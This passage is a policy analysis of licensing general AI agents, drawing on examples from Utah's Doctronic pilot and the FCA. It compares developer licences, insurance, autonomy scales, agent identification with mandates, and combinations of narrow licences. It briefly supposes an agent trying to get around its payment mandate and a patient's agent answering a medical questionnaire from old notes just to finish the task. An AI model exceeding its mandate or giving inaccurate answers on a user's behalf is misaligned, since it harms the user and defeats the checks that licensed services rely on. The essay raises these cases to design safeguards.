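Licensing developers would save much repeated work, since one review could serve thousands of companies that use the same model. It would also address a weakness of scoped licences. Mills warns that an outage, security breach or decline in quality at one model provider could affect many financial firms at once, and a regulator that licenses those firms separately may not anticipate the problem. But a developer's licence cannot show whether Doctronic asks for a recent kidney test, because Doctronic decides that. Developer licensing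 would also burden new developers, which is a reason for some suspicion when an established one proposes it. It could reasonably support service licences but would be a poor substitute for them.

Mills preferred a milder approach for finance, in which the FCA would learn to assess models itself without becoming "a certification function". Officials could then at least question a company's claims about its model.

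Another approach relies on liability backed by compulsory insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance and strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken care. The European Commission left the insurance out of its own 2022 proposal, which it dropped in 2025. The American law professor Gabriel Weil made a related case, mainly about very large harms, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

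Insurance suits general agents better than a task list does, because nobody has to predict every task. An insurer can charge more for an agent that moves money than for one that sorts receipts, and can raise the premium after a bad update. But if an agent costs a million users £50 each, hardly any of them will sue, even though the damage totals £50 million. Insurers also need past claims to set a price, and new agents have almost none. A single faulty model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week, a kind of risk insurers try to avoid.

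Mills grades autonomy by what is left for the person to do, using five roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues. For the decorator's unpaid invoice, they would look roughly like this:

| Person's role | What the AI would do about the debt |
|---|---|
| Operator | Explain how the small claims court works when she asks |
| Collaborator | Work out a plan with her and draft letters that she edits |
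| Consultant | Propose a plan and ask what she would accept as a settlement |
| Approver | Prepare the claim and wait for her to authorise it |
| Observer | Send reminders and file claims within limits she set earlier |

Mills concludes that existing financial rules work well for the first three roles but are strained by the last two. The scale helps a regulator decide where to look harder. Mills also applies it to the FCA's own use of AI, advising the regulator to let AI prepare decisions for officials to approve, but not to let it act while officials only observe.

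The scale is a poor basis for licences, though, because it leaves out the possible loss. An agent that files receipts while its owner observes is much safer than one that transfers a pension with its owner's approval. A person using a single agent can also move through all five roles in ten minutes, and somebody who approves everything without reading it is in practice an observer. A licence would have to depend on both the person's role and the possible loss.

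Agent identification lets banks and other businesses know what they are dealing with. Chan and colleagues made a general proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), and Mills recommends a version for finance. The agent would carry proof of whom it acts for and a mandate setting out what it may do, up to what limit, and how the customer can cancel the mandate. If the decorator's agent tried to pay a supplier £600 under a £200 mandate, the bank would refuse the payment and record the attempt. The limit would hold even if the agent had misunderstood it or was trying to get around it.

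This is the most promising design for general agents because it needs no list of tasks and doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. But it works only if businesses turn away agents without identification, and an agent using the decorator's browser and password may look just like the decorator. It also doesn't check the quality of an agent's decisions, so a properly identified agent can still choose a bad savings account. Mills would develop the standards within Open Finance, a British scheme for sharing financial data, and concedes that AI agents may spread before the standards are ready. The FCA has promised to work on a framework with industry and AI companies but has set no deadline.

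Legislators could also change the rule that makes a waiver necessary. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US House, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe medicines if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would answer the federal question that Doctronic's agreement leaves open, and a successful company would no longer face an end date.

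The bill would also remove many of the safeguards in Utah's pilots, unless states added them back. Its two conditions concern permission to prescribe, and they don't require a formulary, staged physician review or a named person who can be disciplined. The bill would cover only prescribing, so a general agent would still need permission for everything else.

### The case for adding narrow licences together

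A general agent may not need a general licence, because it could plan freely and pass each regulated step to a licensed service. An office manager without any professional qualification can instruct a solicitor, pay suppliers through a bank and collect a prescription for the boss, since only the people who carry out the regulated steps need a licence. Similarly, the decorator's agent would send the claim to a firm like Garfield and the payment to her bank.

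This makes the combinatorial problem far smaller. Ten licensed services need ten reviews, however many ways an agent might combine them. At 250 cases per review, the total would be 2,500, slightly more than Doctronic's nine classes require. Utah has already begun to build such a collection by signing a separate agreement for each company's product, though it did not have general agents in mind.

Outside the regulated steps, limits could depend on how much an action might lose and how easily someone could undo it:

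| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | The agent acts and keeps a record (moving £50 between the decorator's own accounts) | The agent acts within a daily total (sending polite reminders) |
| **Large loss** | The action takes effect after a delay (moving £10,000 between her accounts) | A person approves it and a licensed firm carries it out (starting a claim, transferring a pension) |

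Designers can also move actions from the right-hand column to the left. A bank could hold unusual payments for 24 hours, and an email program could wait ten minutes before sending. Such delays have few drawbacks and do not require understanding the model. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers, so a scheme of this kind would at least fit the regulator's aims.

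### The case against

Combining licences for separate services is safe only if the agent also makes good decisions about which service to use and what to tell it, and those decisions may matter most. Garfield does not advise its clients on whether a claim is worth bringing, so the decorator or her agent has to decide. If she painted the wrong room, she would know to drop the claim, but an agent that has only read her invoices might bring it.

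The narrow services also depend on the client being human. Doctronic's AI asks patients how they feel, and a patient's agent could answer from last year's notes to finish the task. The prescription renewal could then be dangerous even though every part of Doctronic's system worked as the state intended. Before accepting agents as clients, a licensed service would need to know which answers came from a person, and perhaps insist on getting some of them directly from that person.

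Nobody is clearly responsible for the plan as a whole. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant a waiver without the agency that regulates the industry, so an agent working across several fields would need approval from several agencies, each judging its own part. In Britain, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulatory obligations remain with the firm using an agent and with its senior managers. That is clear enough when a bank runs the agent, but if the agent belongs to the customer and comes from a technology company outside the regulatory perimeter, the bank can fairly say that it only followed a valid instruction.

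Reversibility is an imperfect basis for limits, because some actions can be reversed only for a time. If an agent cancels the decorator's van insurance to save money, she can replace it that afternoon, but a policy bought after a crash that evening won't cover the damage. She also has to notice the cancellation in time. Mills points out that an agent may make thousands of small decisions and that harm may occur before the consumer is aware of it.

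Small, reversible actions can also cause harm when many users' agents take them at once. One agent moving one person's savings to a better account does no harm, but if millions of agents using similar models did so on the same morning, a bank could lose a large share of its deposits within hours. One person's mandate cannot prevent this, since every customer would be within their own limit. A regulator would need to monitor the total, much as the Bank of England caps a new bank's total deposits.

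Competition from unlicensed agents may be the hardest problem for this approach. Handing work to licensed services takes time and money, so an unlicensed agent that does everything itself will often be quicker and cheaper. The scheme would therefore work best for payments and prescriptions, where a bank or pharmacist can refuse to deal with an unlicensed agent, and worst for advice, which the user can act on without anyone else's cooperation.

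The objections are strong enough to rule out a single scoped licence for everything a general agent does. They are much weaker against licences for particular regulated actions, provided that the bank, pharmacy or court checks the agent's authority and some firm is responsible for the agent's plan. The company that sells the agent is the obvious choice, because it chooses the model and can see the whole task. At present, a company that offers a general assistant can usually avoid that responsibility by keeping its service outside the scope of regulation.
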